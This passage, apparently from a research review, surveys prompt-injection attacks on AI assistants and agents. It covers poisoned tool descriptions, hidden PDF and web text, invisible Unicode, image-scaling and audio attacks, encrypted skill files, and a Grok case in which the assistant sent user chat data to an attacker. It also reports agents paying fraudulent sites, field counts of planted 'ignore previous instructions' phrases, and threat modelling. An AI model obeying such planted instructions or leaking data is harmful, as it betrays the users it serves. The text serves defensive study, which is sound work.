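Ordinary software has the same problem with code from outside suppliers, and developers have three standard ways to manage it. The first is to pin a version. When the user approves a tool, the software saves a hash of the tool's text, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. If the hash is different next time, the software blocks the tool or asks the user again. The second is signing, in which the publisher attaches a cryptographic mark that shows who issued the text and that nobody has altered it since. The third is to have a person or a program review each new version.

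Pinning guards against changes made after approval, so it would stop a rug pull that rewrites a description. It would not have stopped either of Invariant Labs' experiments, because those descriptions were malicious from the start. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that MCP has no version pinning for descriptions, so each application or framework has to add its own. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that compared a description with an earlier copy.

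Signing protects against impostors and tampering, but a signature shows only who published a text. A dishonest company can sign a malicious description, and so can someone who has stolen an honest company's key. The altered version of Cline was released with the project's own publishing credentials.

Review is the only one of the three that can catch a description that was harmful from the start, but how well it works depends on the reviewer. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner missed 25 of the 45 attacks and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because those descriptions named another tool. A person may do better on a single description but, if changes arrive every week, could start approving them without reading them.

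Review and pinning probably work best for instruction files. A project usually stores these with its code, so an edit can get the same review as any other change, as long as the reviewer's software displays hidden characters.

A pinned description also doesn't guarantee that the tool behaves as before, because the company that runs the server can change what the tool returns. *ProbeID* (2026) tests for this by repeating recorded calls and comparing the answers. In a simulated rug pull, the check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%, but in another test it rejected only three of seven changed tools. The check would be harder to apply to a tool that fetches email, because its answers are supposed to differ each time.

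None of this transfers well to memory, because memory has to change to be useful. The nearest equivalent is a provenance label on each note, which Dash and colleagues recommend but did not test. With such a label, the assistant could refuse to send artwork to an address it had learned only from a web page. The label would also have to be preserved through every later summary, but a single sentence may combine the manager's words with a stranger's.

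## Controlled experiments: content the model reads and people do not see

A PDF can also contain text that the theatre manager doesn't see, like the white line in the printer's email. Her viewer follows the file's drawing instructions, but her assistant uses a different program that extracts the characters and ignores their colour and position. If some letters are white or lie beyond the edge of the page, the assistant can receive text that she can't see, even though both programs are working as designed.

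Other kinds of content have two readings as well.

| Content | What the person gets | What the model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Text with invisible characters | The visible letters | Tokens for the visible and invisible characters |
| PDF or web page | The page as drawn | The text in the file, whether drawn or not |
| Large image | The original | A smaller copy with recalculated pixels |
| Sound | The speech they notice | The whole recording |
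| Encoded text | Gibberish | The same gibberish, which the model may be able to decode |

### A quiz with an invisible sixth problem

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment with two algebra quizzes. Quiz A, the control, had five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. Quiz B looked the same on the page, which Howard checked by comparing the rendered pages. But its text layer, the machine-readable text that software extracts, contained a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation.

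The text layer also contained a request for an AI solver to identify its provider and version, a request for a cryptographic signature, and an instruction borrowed from the film *The Shining*. Two of the visible questions were also in reverse order.

Howard gave each quiz to Claude and to Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. With Quiz A, neither assistant added a problem. With Quiz B, both solved the sixth problem correctly. Claude noted that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and included it "for completeness". Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content and not as instructions, but it still solved the problem. Neither assistant repeated the film phrase, complied with the signing request or visibly answered the question about its identity. Both kept the visible questions in their printed order.

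The four answer sheets show that the hidden text reached both models, since neither would have invented that equation by chance, but they give almost no information about how often this happens. For two successes in two attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 100%, and even that assumes the two assistants are interchangeable. Howard did not control how either product processed the PDF, so an update could change the result. The hidden additions also appeared together, and the stranger ones may have made the assistants more likely to treat the rest as suspicious.

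It is also debatable whether solving the problem was a failure. Howard argues that the request covered the quiz, not every string in the file. That seems right, but a teacher who asked for a "complete" answer sheet might rather have an extra answer, with a note, than a missing one. A third quiz with the sixth problem visible would have shown whether hiding it made a difference.

### Hidden text in documents and web pages

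Many experiments on hidden text in PDFs concern peer review, because some researchers have hidden instructions in their manuscripts for reviewers who use AI. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) first tested whether such text reaches the model, using visible black text as the baseline. Every tool that extracted text from the PDF source passed on the hidden prompts as ordinary text.

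Hidden prompts do not necessarily work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) copied a hidden request for a favourable review from real preprints, added it to papers in white text, and had GPT-4o review them. The reviews were positive, but so were the reviews of the clean papers, and the model ignored an instruction not to mention weaknesses. Without the clean papers for comparison, the positive reviews would have seemed to be an effect of the prompt.

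Hidden prompts had more effect in other tests. The literature review in *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, describes a test of four commercial models on 26 rejected papers, in which carefully written hidden prompts reliably changed the tone of reviews. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites a rise in review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in the author's own tests, hidden prompts had no effect when the user had explicitly asked for criticism.

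*Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) includes the third condition that the quiz experiment lacked. It put multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in PDFs with no prompt, a visible black prompt or an invisible white one, and found that hidden prompts significantly changed models' answers. A model that receives only extracted text gets the same characters whether the prompt is black or white, so hiding the prompt mainly affects whether a person notices it.

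Web pages offer more hiding places than PDFs, such as comments in the code and descriptions meant for search engines. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (Verma and Yadav, 2025), the researchers built 141 pages in two versions, one clean and one with an instruction hidden by one of eight techniques. Two models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B, received each page's full HTML and its visible text and wrote a summary. The researchers read the summaries and judged that the instruction had worked for 41 of 140 injected pages with Llama (29%) and 22 with Gemma (16%).

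All the successes came from four of the eight techniques: page descriptions, comments, fully transparent text and hidden scripts, which succeeded twice. Verma and Yadav also measured how much the summaries of the clean and injected versions differed. This measure is less informative because two summaries of the same clean page would also differ somewhat, and they did not measure that difference. Their results apply only to applications that pass the full HTML to the model.

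Skill files have a similar weakness. *When Skills Lie* (2026) points out that a comment is hidden in the formatted documentation a person views but stays in the raw text the agent loads.

### Invisible characters

Text can also hide instructions without relying on layout. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no visible shape. Some control how neighbouring letters join, and another group, the Tags, includes an invisible counterpart for each basic letter and digit. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) illustrates how a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, can keep zero-width characters as separate tokens. These extra tokens also break up the sequence that a simple filter would match.

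In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested whether models follow instructions written in invisible characters. Each of 30 trivia questions had a correct visible answer and an invisible instruction to give a different one. The instruction was written in either Unicode Tags characters or a binary code made of two zero-width characters. A control version had no hidden instruction. Graves also varied how much the system prompt explained about the encoding and whether the model could run Python programs, and collected 8,308 answers from five models.

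| Model | Followed hidden instruction, no Python | With Python |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

With Python, a model can write a short program to turn the characters back into letters. But these averages include tests in which the system prompt explained the code or at least mentioned it. When there was no hint, models followed at most 1.1% of the instructions without Python and between 0% and 11% with it. Someone who can only send an email can't edit the system prompt, and explaining the code in the visible part of the email would reveal the attack. But an outside toolmaker could put the hint in a tool description.

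Whether a model followed the instructions also depended on the encoding. When given hints and Python, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of those written in Tags. Claude Opus 4 followed every Tags instruction but only 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. A team that tests one encoding on one company's model could therefore miss a weakness that appears with another encoding or another company's model.

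### Images that change when they shrink

Many applications shrink large images before passing them to a model. The simplest method keeps some pixels and discards the rest. If it reduces an image from 512 pixels on each side to 64, it keeps one pixel in every 64. An attacker who changes only those pixels, under 2% of the original, controls the entire small image. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some more weight, so an attacker can change the heavily weighted ones.

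Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) applied this attack to several products, including Google's Gemini web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the agent Genspark. The security company first sent each system test patterns to identify its shrinking method. In Gemini's command-line tool, an ordinary-looking image made the tool email the user's calendar data to an attacker. The tool showed no preview of the image, and its settings approved the connected service's actions automatically. In Vertex AI Studio, the user saw the original image while the model received the shrunken version.

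Trail of Bits showed that the attack could work but did not measure how often it does. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They combined 30 instructions with 10 types of textured scene, such as foliage or woven cloth, to make 300 images. Four commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash) described each image at its original 512 pixels and again after shrinking. An attack counted as successful only if the model reported the hidden text in the small version but not in the original.

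| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---:|---:|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The best existing image generator the researchers tried reached 41% at 64 pixels. *Chameleon* (2025), which adjusts each image based on the model's responses, reports 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for fixed attacks.

A 64-pixel image is about the size of an icon, so the highest figure comes from a stress test and is not an estimate for ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues also tested two agents on web pages that contained the images. The agent reported the hidden instruction in 68% of runs with Gemini 3 Flash, up from 37% with baseline images, and in 30% of runs with GPT-4o, up from 13%. But the agents took an action the attacker wanted in only about 4% of runs, compared with about 2% at baseline. The study's criterion is based on what models recover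 at full size, so the study does not establish that people would miss the text.

### Instructions in sound

An attacker can alter a recording before someone gives it to a model. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made changes that resemble the natural echo of a room. They optimised each 15-second clip on 100 user requests and tested it with 100 new ones. Across 13 open models, average success ranged from 79% to 96% for six kinds of misbehaviour, including refusing a request and misusing a tool. On one of the models, clips optimised on a single request succeeded only 18% to 65% of the time with new requests.

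The method requires access to the internal values of the model or a closely related one. Clips made on open models worked on three commercial voice agents from Mistral and Microsoft, with success rates of 41% to 65% for tool misuse. These rates are higher than an attacker would get with untested clips, because the researchers used only clips that had already worked on the open models. They used acoustic scores, not human listeners, to measure how noticeable the changes were.

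The attacker can also play a sound while the user is speaking. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested ten versions of this attack on eleven agents whose tools ran in a sandbox. Some versions used ultrasound, and others used distorted speech or a foreign language. Without an attack, the agents carried out 76% of the users' requests correctly. During attacks this fell to 25%, and the agents followed the attacker's instruction 49% of the time. The attacks' success rate ranged from 6% for whispering to 82% for one of the ultrasonic methods. In separate physical tests, the attacks generally weakened with distance.

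### Text that a filter cannot read

An encoded message can be in plain view, since neither a person nor a simple filter will decode it. In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI described an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant. A web page contained encrypted instructions and a means of decrypting them. When a user asked for a summary, Grok decrypted the instructions with its code tool and sent the user's chat data to the attacker. The guardrail had checked the page as static text, so it did not check the decrypted instructions. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) credits the attack to Adversa researcher Rony Utevsky. According to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), xAI had known about the attack since June, but Grok was still leaking data when the article appeared on 20 August.

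Unlike the filter, the model could run programs, so it could have more information even when both were given the same text. The designers had presumably assumed that the same text would give both the same information.

Chen, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits*, measured whether an agent decoded instructions separately from whether it obeyed them. They put encoded instructions in skill files for 139 combinations of attack and user task. One version used a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. A layered version added modern encryption and hid the password with the simple cipher. In the main tests, the agent also had skills that explained or performed the decryption. The table shows results as shares of all 139 cases.

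| Model | Simple cipher: decoded | Attack succeeded | Layered: decoded | Attack succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 84.2% | 47.5% | 93.5% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53.2% | 31.7% | 71.2% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 46.8% | 20.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.4% | 5.8% | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 25.9% | 11.5% | 94.2% | 29.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 15.1% | 5.0% | 61.9% | 6.5% |
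| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.4% | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Two programs that scan skills for security problems missed nearly all of these files. One flagged 4.3% of those with the simple cipher and 2.9% of the layered ones, and the other flagged none.

The researchers had shortened the skill files, which probably made the attacks easier. With the original files, the attack success rate in the layered test fell from 40.3% to 1.4% for Gemma-4-31B and from 36.0% to 8.6% for Muse-Glimmer.

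### Does the set of usable forms grow with ability?

A model must first recover a hidden instruction and then obey it. Greater ability could easily help with recovery while making obedience less likely.

The audio test gives the clearest evidence that a model's ability increases the risk. Gemini 3 Pro carried out 93% of requests correctly without an attack and followed 69% of the attackers' instructions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rates were 42% and 27% respectively. Across all eleven agents, the correlation between these two rates works out at about 0.79, or 0.63 without Flash-Lite. Liu and colleagues call this a "capability paradox", since a weak model may resist an attack partly because it doesn't understand the instructions. One exception is Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which was as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro without an attack but followed only 45% of the attackers' instructions.

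Tools also extend what a model can recover. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery* (May 2026) tested whether models could find security clues in disguised source code. The models handled renamed variables and rearranged code well but failed when the material was encrypted, even when the code included the key. Five months later, GPT-6-Sol recovered 94% of the layered instructions in Chen, Chen and Yu's test. The tasks were different, and GPT-6-Sol had a ready-made decryption script, so the improvement may be due more to the script than to the model. In either case, the designer can use a form of content that models couldn't read before, and giving an agent a code tool can let it read more forms without changing the model or the inputs.

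Being better able to read hidden instructions does not seem to make models more likely to obey them. Qwen3.8-27B decoded 78% of the simple-cipher instructions but completed the attack in only 6% of cases. In some of the layered runs, it decoded the first layer, identified a prompt injection, and stopped. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on prompt injection and found a weak negative correlation (−0.28) between attack success and scores on a general-knowledge benchmark. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition with over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its ability.

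Training can also make a newer model more resistant to prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained against automated attacks, resisted it better than the company's earlier models in every evaluation. But these studies mostly concern whether models obey injected instructions, not how many forms of hidden content they can read.

A model can therefore probably recover more forms as its ability and tools improve, while the share of instructions it obeys can fall. This is still a problem for filters because the input has no fixed grammar, so a filter would need to decode everything the model can decode, including forms nobody has tried yet.

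### What the remedies cost

Invisible characters are the easiest to deal with. Software can normalise text before the model receives it, converting it to a standard form and removing characters with no visible effect. However, Graves warns that some zero-width characters are needed to write Indian scripts correctly and to build certain emoji. Removing all of them would damage legitimate messages. A narrower filter could remove Tags and long runs of zero-width characters, but it would miss a new code that used other characters.

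An application can restrict what the model receives from a document to what the user sees. It can render each page as an image, then either pass the image to the model or extract the visible words with optical character recognition (OCR). This would have removed the sixth problem from the quiz. But OCR makes mistakes, and working from images brings back the risks of shrinking them. Either method would also discard useful hidden text, such as image descriptions.

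An application can keep the text layer and check the PDF for signs of hidden text before extracting it. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, generated 29,322 PDFs to test detectors that do this. Their detector, which used both the file's structure and its text, correctly classified 95.9% of files in a balanced set of injected PDFs and harmless but similarly altered ones. PromptGuard, a filter that received only the extracted text, missed many attacks. Another text-only detector got perfect scores but failed checks for shortcuts, which suggests that it had learned quirks of the generated files. This concern applies to some extent to the whole benchmark, since real documents are more varied than its one-page PDFs.

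For images, Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and always showing the user what the model will receive. A size limit would reject many ordinary phone photographs, and a preview does not help when an agent fetches images on its own. Blurring, compression and other standard processing did not help in Zhao and colleagues' tests, where attacks still succeeded 67% to 69% of the time. A detector that compared ten versions of each image reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 24% without rejecting any of 70 clean images, but it requires ten readings of every image.

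Audio defences can interfere with normal use. Liu and colleagues built one that separates the voices in a recording and blocks a second speaker's commands. It reduced the success rate of the best ultrasonic attack from 82% to 34%, but it also falsely flagged 14% of harmless requests made over cafeteria noise and 35% of those made over the sound of an office meeting. For altered recordings, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that a detector based on the model's internal attention caught 93% of attacks, but only 69% once the attacker adjusted the clips to avoid it. A developer who rents a model usually can't inspect its attention.

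Encoded text can't be cleaned up in the same way, because its characters are visible and often legitimate, as in email attachments, which are sent in encoded form. An application could refuse to decode anything from an outside source, but that would block some ordinary work. It could also run the filter again on whatever the code tool returns. This would have given Grok's filter readable text, though the filter might still not have flagged the instructions as an attack.

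What a user perceives in a PDF also depends on how they read it. The text layer lets people search the document and helps assistive technology read it aloud, so a blind teacher using a screen reader might well have heard all six problems.

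## Surveys and field observation: which channels are studied and which are attacked

Few teams can examine every hidden field, character and recording with equal care. A team could set priorities by looking at which channels researchers attack in experiments and which ones attackers use in practice. Evidence of both kinds exists, but it covers some channels much better than others.

### What researchers study

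*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers, 86 of which concern threats to agents. For 74 of these, it records the entry point, the channel through which an attack reached the agent. It also examines what the 25 threat papers with benchmarks (standard sets of tests) cover.

| Entry point | Attack papers (of 74) | Benchmark papers (of 25) |
|---|---:|---:|
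| Conversation: user's message and system prompt | 42 | 9 (user's message) |
| Tool responses | 24 | 14 |
| Environment observations, such as web pages and screenshots | 20 | not stated |
| Retrieved documents | 17 | not stated |
| Messages between agents | 5 | 0 |
| Persistent memory | no total stated | 1 |
| The agent's own reflections | 0 | 0 |

The survey lists eight entry points but reports the user's message and the system prompt together. A paper can use several entry points, so the counts add up to more than the 74 papers.

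Shahriar and colleagues think convenience explains much of this pattern. Testing a conversation requires no tools, stored memory or second agent. Memory is harder to test because some benchmarks clear the context between tasks, which removes a planted note before it can take effect.

Outsiders can affect reflections despite the survey's zero for that channel. Reflections are assessments that some agents make of their own work and feed back to the model. An outsider can't write them directly, but can influence them through something else the agent reads. The survey describes an attack that rewrites retrieved text to change how thoroughly an agent checks its work, but its method counts such an attack under the channel that carried the text.

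### Published lists disagree

Two papers from 2026 divide the inputs differently. Wang and colleagues use three categories (direct, indirect and supply-chain injection) and count 17 direct and 20 indirect attacks among 37 papers, leaving none for the supply chain, although they cite attacks on training data and retrieval databases. Zheng, Luo and colleagues list five attack surfaces in *Risky-Bench*, which tested agents that order food, help in shops and book travel.

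| Input | Shahriar and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Conversational input | Trusted prompt | Agent codebase |
| Web page | Environment observation | Tool observation | External environment |
| Retrieved document | Retrieved document | Supply chain | Probably agent memory |
| Saved note | Persistent memory | No separate category | Agent memory |
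| Message from another agent | Inter-agent communication | No separate category | No separate category |
| Tool description | Tool response | No separate category | No separate category |

The survey counts MCPTox, the benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, under tool responses. A team that used the survey as a checklist might therefore test what its tools return but never read their descriptions.

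The choice of categories also affects the results. Zheng and colleagues separate the outside environment from the feedback of tools that don't interact with it. In their shop tests, attacks through the environment succeeded 14% of the time against Gemini 3. Attacks on tool feedback and the codebase succeeded more than 80% of the time against four agents, including Gemini. Wang and colleagues put the environment and tool feedback under one heading, which would hide much of this difference.

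### Planted instructions on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured how common injected instructions are on web pages. The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and searched for them in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses and produced 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so the researchers checked the matches in groups and individually. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

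They then searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines. This raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites).

Just over half of the injections, 7,887, were in HTTP headers, which a web server sends with a page and browsers use but don't display. None of the three published lists has a category for headers. The researchers accepted every match in a header as genuine, which seems reasonable because a header has little reason to contain such a phrase. However, a single template appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, so one operator or piece of software may account for about half of the affected sites.

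Most of this text doesn't appear to be attempted theft. Site operators added about 78% of it, and only 1.4% came from comments and other user contributions.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---:|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them output garbage | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Changing the task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
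| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Some injections have more than one purpose. Khodayari and colleagues see the main conflict as between website owners and the companies that automatically collect their content. A theatre, for example, might add an injection to its own website to keep its programme notes out of AI training data.

To test whether the instructions work, the researchers took 100 of them and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them, each in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when the model received plain text and 0.2% when it received the server's raw response, including the headers. Raw responses were so long that models gave no usable answer in about a quarter of those runs, so the 0.2% rate is only partly due to resistance. The experiment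 doesn't show whether any agent in real use obeyed one of these instructions.

Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for common phrases. Gemini classified the matches, and people then reviewed the results. Google found pranks, advice for AI summaries, promotion of businesses and attempts to keep agents away. The few attempts to steal data or delete files looked like experiments by individual site owners.

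Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals, so this could be a rise from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

### Text aimed at particular AI systems

Researchers have found other planted text by looking at places where a particular kind of AI system is likely to read it.

**Academic manuscripts.** *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a July 2025 audit that found 18 preprints with concealed instructions for AI reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* reproduces the wording of such instructions, one of which appeared verbatim in seven papers. Nobody has established whether these papers received better reviews as a result. *Publish to Perish* tested real prompts of this kind and found that reviews were equally positive with and without them.

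The 18 papers are also preprints, which anyone can download, often with the files used to typeset them, whereas most journals and conferences keep rejected submissions private. An author who removed the hidden text before posting the preprint would not appear in the count.

**Websites targeting agents that make payments.** In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In one, a website posed as documentation for a programming library and used tricks to rank highly in search results. Its hidden text and machine-readable page data contained instructions for agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The site offered the same purchase to human visitors. Zscaler found ten code repositories from the same source that linked to similar sites.

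The second website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to treat it as the official one.

Zscaler built an agent with payment tools and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox. Two versions of Llama and two of Gemini paid. In the DeBank test, one model classified the fake site as legitimate when it was given alongside other sources, and a different model did so when it was given only the fake site. No model made this error when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

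There is no confirmed victim. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but in larger amounts than the site requested. The site also accepted cards, and Zscaler doesn't report what the attacker received that way. Even so, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, says the campaigns resulted in financial losses. Zscaler may have encouraged this reading by calling its sandbox results "measurable real-world impact". SC Media quotes a Zscaler director who suspects that the attacker chose small sums to stay within agents' spending limits. That is plausible, but a low price could also make human programmers less suspicious.

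*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the email-security company Barracuda reported on 7 October 2026. The sample email had a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden instructions for an assistant that might summarise the mailbox. If the recipient ignored the email, the assistant's summary could present it as urgent. The email came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that check a sender's reputation.

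Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no successful attack on an assistant. But the case shows that someone outside a laboratory has combined ordinary phishing with text aimed at a model, with almost no extra effort.

*Notes from Underground*, by the email-security company Proofpoint, reports that sellers on closed criminal forums advertise programs that generate injections in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. Proofpoint examined some of the output and doubted that agents would process the instructions in one PDF as intended, because of where the tool had put them.

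The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but they don't show how many people have bought the tools or whether the tools work. Proofpoint says most criminals still target people, probably because that works well enough. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered Proofpoint's research in August, so the two reports describe the same observations.

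### What monitoring misses

People find attacks in the channels they monitor. If no one checks tool descriptions for planted text, no one will report attacks through them, even if such attacks occur.

A short calculation shows how little an absence of reports can mean. Let $q$ be a team's initial estimate of the probability that attackers are using a channel. Let $p$ be the probability that monitoring would have noticed. If there are no reports, the revised probability is

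$$\frac{q(1-p)}{1-qp}.$$

Suppose a team starts with a 50% estimate that a channel is being attacked, then detects no attacks. If its monitoring would catch 95% of attacks, the estimate falls to about 5%. If its monitoring would catch only 5%, the estimate falls to about 49%. These figures are invented, but a well-monitored channel such as email may be closer to the first case, and an assistant's saved notes are probably closer to the second.

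Using Common Crawl alone, Khodayari and colleagues found 285 hosts with planted instructions. Adding the two scanning services raised the count to 2,042, about seven times as many, although the web had not changed. Google reports searching the source and extracted text of pages but does not mention headers, where Khodayari and colleagues found half of their cases.

Neither study could cover much of what assistants read. Common Crawl leaves out private mailboxes and most social media. A website can also show planted text only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler a clean page. Both studies searched for known phrases, and Khodayari and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound because their search would miss unfamiliar wording, many other languages and instructions in images.

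Text can influence a model without containing an instruction that a search could find. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites an experiment in which rewriting papers, without changing their scientific content, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. An author could rewrite a paper this way to raise its score, or just to make it clearer.

Researchers keep making new findings as they search new places. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports on researchers who examined llms.txt, a file that some websites provide to guide AI tools. On 120 domains, the file contained unclaimed references that an attacker could take over. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. Kraishan had found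 no overtly poisoned descriptions in the MCP registry. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the searches covered different collections and a malicious toolset can do harm through its code rather than its description.

### Do attackers prefer simple channels?

An optimistic reading of the field data is that attackers mostly use simple methods in familiar places, so a team can concentrate on those. The fraud campaigns used web pages and email, and the criminal tools produce kinds of content that researchers had already shown could carry injections. On the web, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. Google found few signs that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

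But this simplicity comes partly from how people searched. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tell the model to abandon its current task. Their search terms included many variants of "ignore previous instructions", so they were bound to find mostly that kind of text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists similar phrases as common triggers in a study by the security company Forcepoint. A subtler attack would probably contain none of these phrases.

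The criminal forums are better evidence on this point because Proofpoint observed what sellers offered and did not depend on finding a phrase in a web page. They support the view that criminals start with published ideas. But Proofpoint saw only the forums it had access to, and an attacker with a new method might not advertise it.

One exception is HTTP headers, which are simple to use but were not a familiar channel on published lists. Khodayari and colleagues note that Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes real-world injections that were obfuscated or generated dynamically. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a group that put a prompt in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. A team that builds such a tool might list the script as the object of analysis and forget that the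 model could also treat its text as instructions.

The data therefore show only that most of the fraud attempts people have found used web pages or email. This is a good reason to test those channels first, but not good evidence that attackers prefer them to URL parameters, tool descriptions or memory, for which nobody has published a comparable count. Companies that run assistants could produce one by randomly sampling the contexts their models receive, with users' permission, and examining the text from every source without first filtering for known phrases.

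## Trials of threat-modelling methods

Sampling real contexts can help a team whose assistant is already in use, but before launch the team has to work from its plans. Several published methods guide that work. In *Threat modeling*, Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020) describe threat modelling as four questions, taken from the security author Adam Shostack: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. An undocumented input channel is a gap in the answer to the first question, but trials of the methods have mostly tested how well people answer the second.

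### STRIDE on the email assistant

The usual starting point is STRIDE, a Microsoft method named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (impersonating a user or program), tampering (altering data or software), repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining access that the system should refuse). Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen divide the method into four steps in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*.

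The team first draws a data-flow diagram and writes down its assumptions. The theatre assistant's diagram has four outside parties, two processes and two data stores (the saved notes and the contract folder). Data that moves both ways needs two arrows, so the diagram has 13 arrows if the assistant only reads the contracts.

The second step assigns threat categories to each type of element.

| Type of element | Number in the diagram | Categories to check | Checks |
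|---|---:|---|---:|
| Outside party | 4 | Spoofing, repudiation | 8 |
| Process | 2 | All six | 12 |
| Data store | 2 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 6 |
| Data flow | 13 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 39 |
| Total | 21 | | 65 |

In the third step, the analysts make each check using "threat trees", which break a category down into specific threats. In the fourth, they document the threats they found.

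The arrow labelled "email", for example, runs from the mail provider to the assistant's code. Under tampering, the analyst asks whether someone could alter a message in transit, and notes that the connection is encrypted. Under information disclosure, the same encryption stops anyone reading the message. Under denial of service, someone could flood the mailbox. All three answers can be correct, but none covers the printer, who can put instructions in an email without intercepting or altering anything. An analyst who already knows about prompt injection could record it as elevation of privilege in the model, but the checks on this arrow would not help an analyst discover it.

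The arrow also hides the separate fields. Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr explain in *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (2006) that one label, such as "Logon Information", can stand for a username, a password, a server name and more. This keeps a diagram readable. In the assistant's diagram, the "email" arrow gets three checks however many fields it carries, whereas thirty fields drawn separately would need 90.

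A second shortcut can leave a whole source unexamined. In STRIDE, analysts can merge similar elements and examine one on behalf of the rest, a step called "reduction" in the documentation. The team might reasonably merge the arrows from the mail provider, the calendar service and the web, then examine only email. They would then have no reason to ask who can write the title of a calendar entry.

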